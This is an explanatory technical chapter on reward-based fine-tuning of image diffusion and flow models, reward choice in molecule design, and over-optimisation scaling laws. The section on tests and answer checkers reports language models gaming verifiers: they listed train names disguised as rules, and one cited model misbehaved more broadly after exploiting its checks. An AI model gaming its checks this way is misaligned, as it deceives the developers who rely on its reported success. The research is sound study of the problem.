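DPOK fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 against ImageReward, a reward model trained on human assessments of images. Its training objective multiplied the reward by 10 and the KL sum by 0.01, so one nat of KL offset 0.001 points of reward. Training sampled 10 images at a time, made five updates on each batch, and stopped after 20,000 images. Black and colleagues later outscored the published DPOK results on the same four prompts without a KL penalty, but their learning rate was 30 times higher, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

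### Adding noise to a flow model

Many recent image generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5, are flow models. Developers train them on straight-line mixtures of a real image x_0 and pure noise x_1,

x_t = (1 − t) x_0 + t x_1

and the network learns to predict the velocity v = x_1 − x_0, the direction from image to noise. To generate a picture, the sampler starts from noise at t = 1 and follows the predicted velocity backwards to t = 0. This amounts to solving an ordinary differential equation (ODE), and the only random event is the draw of the starting noise.

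That leaves a policy gradient with nothing to adjust. Once x_t is known, the next image is certain, so the model never tries alternatives and its steps have no spread of probability to shift. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solve this by replacing the ODE with a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which adds fresh noise at every step:

dx = [ v + (σ² / 2t)( x + (1 − t) v ) ] dt + σ dw

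Here dw is the random noise and σ sets its size. The expression x + (1 − t)v equals the network's estimate of x_1, the noise still in the image. Since t runs backwards, the added term removes extra predicted noise at each step to offset the fresh noise. In the limit of very small steps, the SDE gives the same distribution of images as the ODE at every value of t.

Suppose one coordinate is 1.0 at t = 0.5, and the network's velocity of 0.4 implies a clean value of 0.8 and a noise value of 1.2. For a step of 0.1, the ODE moves the coordinate to 1.0 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.96. Flow-GRPO sets σ = a√(t/(1 − t)) with a = 0.7, so σ is 0.7. The SDE instead moves the coordinate to 1.0 − 0.1 × (0.4 + 0.49 × 1.2) ≈ 0.90 and then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.7 × √0.1 ≈ 0.22.

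Each step is now a Gaussian, and GRPO applies almost unchanged. Liu and colleagues draw groups of 24 images per prompt and use each image's advantage for every step of its trajectory. The KL divergence of a step also has a closed form:

D = (Δt / 2) ( σ(1 − t)/(2t) + 1/σ )² ‖v_θ − v_base‖²

In this formula, the divergence depends on the noise level that the developer chose as well as on how far the model has moved. Halfway through denoising, the same change in velocity adds about 32 times as many nats with a = 0.1 as with a = 0.7. A KL coefficient or a limit on the total KL that was tuned at one noise level is therefore wrong at another.

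The noise level a also affects learning. In the team's text-rendering runs, the model explored too little at a = 0.1, and the reward rose slowly. Raising a to 0.7 sped up training, and raising it to 1.0 brought no further gain. Still larger values damaged the images so badly that the reward fell to zero.

Generating training images takes a lot of compute, so Liu and colleagues use only 10 denoising steps during training and return to the usual 40 for deployment. This reduction made training more than four times faster on all three of their tasks without lowering the final reward. Going down to 5 steps gave no consistent improvement. They ran these tests without the KL penalty.

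With this setup, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium improved from 63% to 95% on GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check counts, colours and positions. Its accuracy at rendering requested text rose from 59% to 92%. Some of the improvement carried over to harder prompts. A model trained to draw two to four objects drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%.

### Alternatives to the policy gradient

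Reward-weighted regression needs the fewest changes to ordinary training. The developer generates images, scores them, and continues normal diffusion training on them, giving high-scoring images more weight. The weight can grow exponentially with the score, or be 1 for images that score above a threshold and 0 for the rest. The method works with any score because it only uses the score as a weight.

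Weighting the exact log-probability in this way approximately maximises reward under a KL constraint, but the diffusion training loss is only a bound on the log-probability, so this justification does not hold exactly for diffusion models. The weights are also never negative, so a low-reward image has less influence on training but never makes the model less likely to generate it.

DDPO did better than reward-weighted regression at increasing file size, decreasing file size and raising aesthetic score. The regression runs collected 10,000 images between rounds of training, while DDPO collected 256, so Black and colleagues tested whether this difference explained the result. Collecting fewer images per round helped regression up to a point and then hurt it, and it never matched DDPO. Liu and colleagues also found regression weaker on a flow model, where it did not improve over time. Of the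 methods they compared with Flow-GRPO, the closest in performance was an online version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to favour the best image in each group over the worst. DPO also works with a black-box score, because it needs only a ranking.

When the reward is differentiable, the developer can skip reinforcement learning. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) introduce DRaFT, which passes the reward's gradient back from the image through the sampler to the model's parameters. DRaFT raised scores from the LAION aesthetics predictor more than 200 times faster than DDPO. The comparison used new DDPO results from Black, because a bug had affected those in the original DDPO paper.

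The gradient does not need to pass through the whole trajectory. Clark and colleagues found that gradients tended to explode as they passed back through more steps, and that using only the last step gave the highest reward for a given amount of computation. In *DiffusionNFT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe such methods as limited to tuning the late, low-noise steps. But all steps share the same parameters, and Clark and colleagues showed that training through the last step changed the model's behaviour throughout sampling.

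DRaFT needs a differentiable reward, so it cannot use a byte count or a human click. To train for small files, Clark and colleagues wrote a differentiable version of JPEG compression and rewarded images that changed little when compressed and restored. The results looked similar to DDPO's, with plain backgrounds and smooth subjects. However, the reward was no longer file size itself, and using such a substitute adds another way for the score to differ from the goal.

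DiffusionNFT accepts black-box scores and avoids step probabilities too. Zheng and colleagues generate finished images with any sampler and convert each score to a number r between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for an image that is average for its prompt. They then add noise to the images, as in ordinary training, and minimise

r ‖v⁺ − v‖² + (1 − r) ‖v⁻ − v‖²

where v is the usual training target. In the simplest setting, v⁺ is the new model's velocity and v⁻ is its mirror image around the velocity of the model that collected the data. Suppose the old velocity is 0 and the target is 1. The loss is then smallest when the new velocity is 2r − 1. A perfect image pulls the velocity all the way to 1, an average image leaves it at 0, and a worthless image pushes it to −1.

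Without the push away from bad images, DiffusionNFT's rewards collapsed almost at once, whereas training only on good samples is a strong baseline for language models. DiffusionNFT reached 98% on GenEval within about 1,000 iterations, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 95%. Across four tasks, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times faster in elapsed time. It also used no guidance, even though removing it lowered the starting score from 63% to 24%.

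The loss compares the new model only with the one that collected the data, which Zheng and colleagues update continually. Like PPO's clipping, this can slow each change but does not keep the model near the base model, which leaves a gap in protection against over-optimisation. When they replaced the collecting model after every iteration, training progressed quickly at first and then became unstable, so they blend in the new parameters gradually. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends the method to generators that predict an average velocity over a stretch of the trajectory.

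| Method | Works with a black-box score? | What it trains on |
|---|---|---|
| DDPO, DPOK | Yes | Stored trajectories from a noisy sampler |
| Flow-GRPO | Yes | Stored trajectories, after converting the ODE to an SDE |
| Reward-weighted regression | Yes | Finished images and their weights |
| DRaFT | Only through a differentiable substitute | Gradients through the scorer and sampler |
| DiffusionNFT | Yes | Finished images and their scores |

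### Sharing one reward among many steps

DDPO and Flow-GRPO give every step in a trajectory the same credit, even though early steps determine the layout of an image and late steps fill in texture. An early mistake that later steps repair therefore earns full credit if the final image scores well.

In DPOK, Fan and colleagues partly address this problem by training a value network to predict the final reward from the current noisy image, then subtracting its prediction from the actual reward at each step. On the prompt "A dog on the moon", this raised the ImageReward score from 0.86 to 1.51.

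*Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (Savani, Kveton and colleagues, 2026) measures each step's contribution directly. From every noisy image, the method generates a five-step deterministic preview of the finished image and scores it. A step's credit is the change it makes to the preview score. If four successive previews score 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9, the three intervening steps receive credits of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3. These add up to the overall improvement of 0.4, so the method rewards improvement rather than simply rewarding good previews. All images in a group start from the same noise, so differences in score come from the steps alone.

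Their method learned faster than Flow-GRPO with every reward tested and finished with a higher score in three of four settings. The difference was smaller on a measure not used in training. After training on PickScore, a model of human preferences between images, their method scored 0.71 on GenEval with guidance, compared with 0.68 for Flow-GRPO. Both scored 0.60 without guidance.

The credit rule is greedy because it penalises a step that lowers the score now, even if that step allows a larger gain later. Savani and colleagues tried using generalised advantage estimation to pass some credit for later gains back to earlier steps, but found that the plain gains worked best. Ahmadian and colleagues found the opposite in language models, where longer-range credit (a higher λ) gave more reward. The results may differ because the intermediate values in the language model come from a value network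 that is still learning, while here they come from scoring a preview directly.

The previews also require about ten times as many scorer calls. The method was still faster in elapsed time with neural scorers running on GPUs, but it may not be if each score requires a person or a slow program. Early previews can also be blurry, so the scorer has to rate images unlike those it was trained on.

Other methods also assign credit more finely across the sampling steps. TempFlow-GRPO weights the advantage by the noise level at each step, and Granular-GRPO trains only the first half of the steps. TreeGRPO arranges the trajectories as a search tree, and *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that it trains 2.4 times faster at the same quality. *ReSC-Flow-GRPO* (2026) points out that these methods still do not account for which part of the image led to the reward.

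The same difficulty affects diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill in a few tokens at each step. According to *DACA-GRPO* (2026), three existing methods assign one advantage to the whole text, so a step that fills in a key operator in a calculation gets the same credit as one that fills in routine words. These models also lack the exact step probabilities that image models have, so the methods must estimate them, with some bias. In October 2026, *DTCA* (2026) still described credit for individual tokens during denoising as underexplored.

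### Training with one sampler and deploying another

Flow-GRPO trains on images from a noisy 10-step sampler, while users see images from a deterministic 40-step one. The two samplers match exactly only when the steps are infinitely small. In the single-coordinate example, the step leaves predicted noise with a weight of 0.351 and adds fresh noise of 0.221. Independent noises combine as the root of the sum of their squares, giving 0.415 instead of the scheduled 0.400. The problem is worse at the last of ten evenly spaced steps, where the formula adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.07 that no later step removes.

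Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Liu and colleagues found that 40-step images from the two samplers looked identical, but that cutting the noisy sampler to 10 steps caused colour drift and blurred details. They argue that this does little harm because GRPO only compares images within a group, and training was faster with fewer steps. Savani and colleagues object that scorers were trained on clean images, so noise in the samples degrades the reward. They changed the sampling update so that predicted and fresh noise together always match the schedule, with no fresh noise at the last step. Rewards then rose faster for both their own method and Flow-GRPO.

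These findings are compatible. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which largely cancels the effect of a flaw shared by every image in the group but not of noise that varies from image to image. Liu's team also changed the number of steps, and taking fewer steps can save enough time to outweigh the loss of quality, whereas Savani's team changed the sampler's noise.

In either case, the reward logged during training is computed on images that no user will see. Developers should also regularly score samples from the deployment sampler, as Liu and colleagues did when they evaluated with 40 steps. DDPO avoids the problem by using the same sampler throughout.

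DiffusionNFT needs no step probabilities, so it can collect its images with a deterministic sampler. Zheng and colleagues found that deterministic samplers gave better results than noisy ones, most clearly on PickScore, which is sensitive to noise.

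## Choosing between a learned reward and an exact one

Policy-gradient methods work with any score, so the developer has to choose one. A learned reward model sometimes gives a bad output a high score, and training then makes such outputs more common. An exact reward, computed by a fixed rule or program, doesn't make this kind of mistake, but training may still over-optimise it.

An exact reward can still be over-optimised, because it prevents only one of the two ways a score can fail. It rules out scoring errors, such as LLaVA's when it took a caption painted into an image as evidence of six turtles. But what it measures correctly may be only part of the goal.

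*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, ranks learned checkers below executable ones because a learned checker's verdicts are supported only by experience, not by a guarantee. It also cites evidence that agreement with the truth drops sharply once a program can no longer check the result. But a program guarantees only that it has applied its rule, and developers can tell whether that rule matches the goal only by testing it, so this too depends on experience.

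### Exact scores for incomplete goals

Optimising a correctly measured reward can still lead far from the goal. When Black and colleagues trained a model to produce large image files, it ended up producing pure noise. JPEG saves space by exploiting regularities among neighbouring pixels, and noise has almost none, so the pictures with the largest files, and therefore the highest reward, contain no animal. For their example pictures, they picked by hand the last checkpoint before each model began to deteriorate. Rewarding small files instead would favour a blank picture if training went far enough, because a single flat colour compresses best.

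ROUGE, the word-overlap metric for summaries, is also an exact score. Stiennon and colleagues tested it as a target using best-of-n, which draws n outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one, with no training. Best-of-n depends only on how a scorer ranks the outputs, so it allows a fair comparison between scorers with different scales. They drew up to 2,048 summaries per post from a model trained by imitation, and labellers compared the selected summaries with human-written ones. As n grew, quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, with ROUGE than with any of three reward models.

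This fits the finding that ROUGE's agreement with labellers fell to chance on the tuned model's summaries, while the reward models still agreed with labellers 62% of the time. Two good summaries may differ in ways that word counts don't capture. In 97% of cases, the larger reward model preferred an original summary to a version with the people's roles swapped, although the swap leaves most of the words in place.

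The reward models also made mistakes that ROUGE would not. Stiennon and colleagues took summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The smaller reward model gave the altered version a higher score about two times in three, and the larger one about one time in four. Even so, the reward models were better targets than ROUGE, because their errors mattered less than what word overlap fails to measure.

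### Molecule design

Drug discovery has a similar problem, but the true score comes from laboratory tests, which take a long time. Chemists therefore train a model on past experiments to predict whether a molecule will act on a target protein, then use a generator to search for molecules with high predicted activity.

Renz and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, tested whether generators exploit such predictors. They split each of three datasets in half and trained three random forests, collections of decision trees whose score is the share of trees that classify a molecule as active. One forest supplied the reward. The other two were held out to check the result, one trained on the same half with a different random seed and one trained on the other half. As three different optimisation methods raised the reward, the held-out scores lagged well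 behind and sometimes fell. They concluded that the generators were exploiting quirks of one particular model and its data.

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, blamed the data and the predictors instead. They set aside a tenth of each dataset, added close chemical variants of those molecules, and compared the forests on them before any optimisation. Forests trained on different halves disagreed by about 0.3 on average among the molecules that the reward rated highest. On one dataset, molecules with a reward of 0.5 to 0.6 scored below 0.2 on the forest trained on the other half, so the same gap would have appeared even if the generator had exploited nothing.

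The generated molecules' held-out scores did not fall below the range expected for their level of reward. The datasets were small, with 667 to 842 molecules, of which only 40 to 140 were active, so forests of equal accuracy could easily give high scores to different molecules.

Langevin and colleagues also built two tasks on which the forests' predictions agreed from the start. In one, they placed similar molecules in both halves of the data. In the other, they used more trees and required at least three training examples at the end of each branch. The gap between reward and held-out scores mostly disappeared. However, they started the generators from the molecules they had set aside, while Renz and colleagues had started from a random sample of a large public database, so some of the improvement may have come from starting closer to the predictors' training data. Langevin and colleagues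 accept that their analysis does not rule out exploitation.

For someone choosing a reward, the method matters more than the dispute over blame. Comparing two predictors on real molecules before a run takes little compute and shows how far a high score can be trusted. But the held-out scorers are still models, so neither experiment measured real activity. Iktos' *Molecular assays simulator to unravel predictors hacking in goal directed molecular generations* (2023) reports that generated molecules are often inactive when chemists make and test them, mostly because over-optimising the predicted scores causes the real ones to stagnate or fall.

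Both teams also saw a problem that better predictors would not have solved, because the reward covered activity but not stability or ease of manufacture. Even when all the forests agreed, one generator produced molecules with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains containing sulphur-sulphur bonds, which no chemist would pursue as drugs.

Rule-based scores in chemistry have the same kind of gap. A docking program computes how well a molecule fits a protein. According to *In Search of Beautiful Molecules*, a generator rewarded for this score may add long, flexible chains that touch the protein in more places but make the molecule harder to synthesise and less able to pass through membranes. A novelty check that looks only for exact matches is even weaker. *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation* describes AddCarbon, a deliberately useless generator that passes such a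 check by making minimal edits to known molecules.

A learned score can fill part of this gap. *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning* describes a model trained on chemists' ratings and used to steer a generator towards either favourable or unfavourable scores. Molecules generated for unfavourable scores had long flexible chains and reactive groups, while those generated for favourable scores looked like ordinary drugs. The learned score therefore penalised the same feature that a docking score can encourage, although the evidence is a visual inspection of examples.

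### Tests and answer checkers for language models

Reasoning and coding models often train on exact rewards, a practice called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A checker compares the model's answer with a known solution or runs its code against tests. Some models have learned to pass the check without doing the task.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a general rule that explains the direction, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The usual checker tests whether the rule gives the right label to every train in the problem. A model can pass this test without finding a general rule by listing the eastbound trains by name. Helff and colleagues therefore check each answer again after renaming every train and car, which makes a list of names fail but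 doesn't affect a real rule.

OpenAI's GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, all trained with RLVR, produced such lists, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral never did. The models produced 40 lists in the easier half of the difficulty levels and 458 in the harder half. GPT-5-mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Some answers put the list inside the syntax of a rule, which made it look valid at a glance.

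These models differ in many ways besides RLVR, so the comparison alone does not establish the cause. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two identical base models with the Olmo 3 procedure, changing only the checker. With the usual checker, a gap between the two scores opened midway through training and kept growing. With the renaming checker as the reward, the gap stayed near zero. The renaming checker is also an exact rule, so the remedy here was a more complete rule rather than a learned judge. All the evidence comes from one family of logic puzzles.

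Weak tests for code have done less damage. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 short programming tasks. Some runs used the original tests as the reward, about three per task, and others a larger set of about 105 per task. Zhang set the design and main analyses in advance and ran five random seeds for 400 steps each. On new tasks, always scored with the larger set, the model trained on the larger set scored only 0.2 percentage points higher at the end of training, with a 90% interval from −0.4 to 0.7.

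The weak tests did reward wrong code. Zhang examined all 2,821 cases in which a program earned the reward but failed the larger set, and judged 48% of the programs to be wrong. The other failures reflected problems with the tests. In two other model families, the shares of wrong programs were 45% and 63%. The weak tests overstated the model's success by 8.4 points, but the rate of falsely rewarded programs stayed level from the first training steps. The models already wrote the same wrong programs before training, so training seems to have preserved existing errors rather than introduced new ways to exploit the tests.

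These results probably differ from Helff's because Helff's models could use the same exploit on every task. Each reward for listing names on one train puzzle reinforced a habit that also worked on the others, whereas an incorrect program that passes three weak tests on one task is usually no help on the next. Zhang's models were also small and the training runs short, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

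Loose tests are common in larger coding tasks. According to Zhang, a 2026 audit by Rajan found that 25% to 28.5% of the tasks examined in two public benchmarks had tests that accepted at least one wrong solution. This is the share of tasks where a model could be rewarded for a wrong solution, not how often that happens.

Zhang cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model that learned to exploit its checks went on to misbehave much more broadly. In work by Beigi and colleagues, which Zhang also cites, training on an accurate reward cut the rate of exploitation to 3% but did not remove the underlying ability to exploit. The wrong programs in Zhang's own experiment looked like honest attempts, and Zhang did not test whether rewarding them has wider effects.

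### Why the training score cannot settle the matter

Better checking would matter less if developers could spot the problem in their logs. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analysed a checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let p be the share of answers that the checker accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The reward is p, but the true success rate is

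p(1 − q)

Suppose training raises p from 0.60 to 0.80 while q rises from 0.10 to 0.40. The reward has gone up by a third, and true success has fallen from 0.54 to 0.48. In general, success falls whenever

p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p)

The left side is the success lost as a larger share of accepted answers are wrong, and the right side is the success gained as more answers are accepted. The rise in that share can reinforce itself, because wrong answers influence the update in proportion to their share of the accepted ones. It can also reverse if learning to give correct answers instead of rejected ones moves the model away from the accepted wrong answers. Moya and colleagues also produced this pattern in a language model, whose reward rose while its correctness fell.

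They then prove that the training record alone cannot show whether the checker has accepted wrong answers. The proof compares two worlds with the same checker and the same model, one in which every accepted answer is correct and one in which some are wrong. The checker returns the same verdicts in both, so training produces the same logs. A monitor that relies only on those logs cannot tell the two worlds apart, however much data it collects. The proof assumes that the monitor has no other information about correctness, so it no longer applies if a person independently checks even a small sample of the answers.

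### Exact and flawed checkers on the same task

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which a program can compute the true score of every output. A list of rules allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. There are 124,416 possible requests, few enough for a program to work out exactly which features determined each decision. A model with 4 billion parameters had to explain each decision, and its true score depended on both how many of the features it cited had determined the decision and how many determining features it left out.

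They trained the model for 150 steps on this score and, in separate runs, on flawed versions of it. Before training, they also measured how often each checker preferred the worse of two test explanations. The true score started at 0.731:

| What the checker rewarded | Preferred the worse explanation | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| The true score | 0% | 0.871 |
| The true score, with some related features lumped together | 3% | 0.825 |
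| Citing the features that mattered, with no penalty for extras | 13% | 0.692 |
| Citing enough features to settle the decision | 21% | 0.667 |
| Stating the right decision | 50% | 0.714 |

(The first two training results are averages of two runs.)

The third and fourth checkers led to over-optimisation. Neither penalised irrelevant features, so the model padded its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three determined the decision. The fourth checker gave a score of 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. The checker for the right decision ranked explanations no better than chance, yet it did less harm. The model already stated the right decision almost every time, so the outputs within nearly every group had identical scores and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

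This comparison separates the effects of exactness and completeness better than the other studies do. All five checkers in the table are fixed programs, and the results depended on what each one left out. In another run, a language model identified which features an explanation cited, and a program still computed the score. That run did about as well as the one trained on the true score, so using a learned model for this narrow task did no harm.

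Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models and software. Training with the fourth checker gave a lower true score than exact training in all ten repeat runs. The difference was clear in seven of them, but its size varied. The task is unusual because its true score can be computed, and the results may not carry over to open-ended writing.

### When to use each, and when to combine them

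An exact reward is the better choice when passing the check is nearly the same as doing the task, as in mathematics with known answers. It always gives the same output the same score, it takes little compute, and developers can read the rule and fix it, as Helff and colleagues did. Outside mathematics and code, *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* describes ether0, a 24-billion-parameter model that beat all earlier general-purpose chemistry models after reinforcement learning on 577,790 tasks based on experimental data. Flow-GRPO also made its large gains with rule-based scores for object placement and rendered text, although the placement score relies on a learned object detector.

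A learned reward is the better choice when people can recognise quality but cannot write a rule for it. Summaries are the clearest example here, since even flawed reward models were better targets than ROUGE. However, a reward model can give wrong scores to outputs unlike those it was trained on, and a long fine-tuning run is likely to produce some of these outputs.

Combining a learned reward with an exact one makes sense when a rule can check something essential but not everything that matters. In drug design, *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* recommends adding basic chemical constraints to the reward, such as limits on a molecule's properties and filters for unwanted structures. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) starts from an answer check for medical questions and adds penalties for giving the answer too early and for putting the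 reasoning in the wrong place, which are ways to earn the reward without proper reasoning. Such penalties deal with shortcuts that developers already know about.

How the exact and learned scores are combined also matters. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a reward model adds a score for clarity, a wrong answer with a clarity score of 2.5 beats a correct one with a clarity score of 1.0, which totals only 2.0. Reward models have no natural scale, so this can easily happen by accident. Counting the clarity score only when the answer is correct prevents this, but leaves the model being trained with no signal on questions it always gets wrong.

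Developers can test either kind of reward before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes feeding a checker many varied inputs to find wrong outputs it accepts. Zhang drew 16 solutions per task from the model before training and counted those that passed the weak tests but failed the larger set. The counts closely tracked where false rewards later appeared in training (rank correlation 0.80) but did not predict how much harm those rewards would do.

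## How far a language model can be optimised against a learned reward

Training against a reward model can improve a language model for a while before the reward model's errors outweigh the gains, so developers need to know how long it will stay useful. The main evidence from human judgements comes from Stiennon and colleagues, who tuned a series of summarisers against an early reward model. They varied the strength of optimisation by giving each summariser a different KL penalty weight, and had labellers compare its summaries with human-written ones. As optimisation got stronger, quality rose, then fell, and was eventually inversely related to the reward model's predictions.

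One of these models had moved 250 nats from the base model. Over a 48-token summary that is more than 5 nats per token, so the model was typically about 180 times as likely as the base model to pick the tokens it wrote. Each point on the curve is the end of a separate training run with a different penalty, so the curve doesn't show how a single model changes during training. The result also comes from one task and one early reward model, and the peak might have come later with a better reward model.

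The reward model's average accuracy is of little use in predicting such a decline. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers make small edits that improved summaries, then checked whether their final, larger reward model preferred the edited versions. It preferred them 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. But when the edits shortened the summary, the model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, against 76.4% for people. This 13.8-point gap reflects the length bias described earlier. Training can exploit the bias by making summaries longer, although the experiment does not show that length caused the eventual decline.

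### Measuring the curve with a synthetic judge

Gao and colleagues replaced human labellers with their 6-billion-parameter gold model so that they could trace such curves across many reward models. In each pair of responses, the gold model always marked the one it scored higher as preferred. The team kept a tenth of the 100,000 labelled pairs for testing and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n. Their policies were GPT-3 models fine-tuned on human demonstrations to follow a wide range of written instructions. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, except in one experiment on its effects.

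The scores were shifted so that the base policy averaged zero, and the gold scores were scaled to a variance of one. A gold reward of 1 is therefore an improvement of one standard deviation over the base policy's average.

For best-of-n, a short calculation gives the KL divergence. Let u be the share of the base model's responses that have a lower proxy score than a given response. Choosing the best of n draws multiplies that response's probability by n uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 draws must all score lower. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the chosen responses gives, if there are no ties,

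KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This is 1.4 nats for the best of 10, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10.0 for the best of 60,000.

### The two fitted laws

Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas described the gold reward when they wrote them in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

PPO: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, α sets how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation reduces the gain. This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.

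The peak is where the derivative with respect to d is zero. For best-of-n, α − 2βd = 0, so

d = α/(2β), KL = α²/(4β²), peak reward = α²/(4β)

For PPO, α − β log d − β = 0, so

d = e^(α/β − 1), KL = e^(2α/β − 2), peak reward = β e^(α/β − 1)

With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward for best-of-n peaks at 1 when d = 2, or 4 nats. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold reward for PPO peaks at 1.36 when d = e, or about 7.4 nats.

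| KL (nats) | d | Best-of-n gold reward | PPO gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 0.87 | 1.36 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.00 | 1.23 |

Both curves are fairly flat near the top, so stopping somewhat early gives up little of the gain. In the best-of-n example, 1 nat gives three quarters of the maximum gain and takes about 6 samples per prompt, while reaching the peak takes about 147.

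Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. They chose the form of the PPO law after trying several alternatives, but it cannot be right near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. Versions with a finite slope there either predicted reward less well at larger divergences or needed an extra parameter. The team found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, so a developer cannot calculate the gold reward from the training score.

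The laws also describe averages over many prompts, and single prompts can behave quite differently. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 responses according to a 12-million-parameter proxy was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100, an answer about a tornado, had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000, an answer about potholes, had a gold score of 0.55. The gold model scored this wrong answer above the right one, which shows that these curves measure agreement with a larger reward model, not quality itself.

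### What moves the peak

A larger reward model allowed more optimisation. With a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and 90,000 training comparisons, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the reward model's size. For PPO, Gao and colleagues could hold α constant across all sizes and let only β fall as the reward model grew. A lower β makes the peak later and higher. If β falls from 0.5 to 0.4 in the PPO example, the peak moves from 7.4 to 20 nats and the gold reward there rises from 1.36 to 1.79.

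A modest error in the estimate of β can put the PPO law's predicted peak far from the real one, because α/β appears in an exponent. This limits the law's usefulness to developers.

More preference data also raised the gold reward and reduced the later decline, though the coefficients did not follow as clean a trend. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and repeating the same data did not get them past this threshold. Averaged across sizes, one pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a test loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Four passes over the same data gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Larger reward models did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass the threshold, but Gao and colleagues warn that other results inside OpenAI contradicted this.

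Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, as one would expect. But the two peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The team had expected the larger policy to exploit the reward model sooner. The pattern held with both a 12-million-parameter and a 3-billion-parameter proxy, but two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

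### Why equal KL does not mean equal optimisation

PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to over-optimise. This is because best-of-n only chooses among responses the base model already writes, using nothing but their proxy scores, while PPO changes the model's parameters step by step, and each step can also cause changes unrelated to the reward.

Suppose PPO trains a model to begin every answer with "Certainly", which the base model did 1% of the time, and the word does not affect the reward model's score. This change alone produces a KL divergence from the base model of log 100, or 4.6 nats. Best-of-n sampling reaches the same divergence by picking the highest-scoring of about 270 responses, which raises the reward, whereas adding "Certainly" does not.

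The KL divergence also grows differently in best-of-n and PPO. In best-of-n it rises with the logarithm of n, so each further nat requires almost three times as many samples. In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a run twice as long reached about four times the divergence. Best-of-n therefore needs a lower limit in nats than PPO, because a shared limit would either stop PPO too early or allow far too much selection in best-of-n.

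Proxy reward is a better basis for comparing PPO and best-of-n. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the curves for the two methods looked much more alike. PPO at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward to match best-of-n's gold reward, but it later reached a higher peak.

### Preference training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model, and with it the most obvious source of the trouble. In its standard form, it trains on a fixed set of human choices, raising the probability of each chosen response relative to the rejected one. Its loss is the reward-model loss with the score r(y) replaced by

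β log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

where π is the policy, π_ref is the base model and β, as in the KL penalty, controls how far the policy moves. The policy thus serves as its own reward model.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that quality still rises and then falls as KL divergence grows. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation data, using seven values of β, and measured quality by having GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Runs that allowed a large divergence often did best after a quarter of a pass through the data and then got worse, so a developer who evaluated only at the end of each pass would miss the best model.

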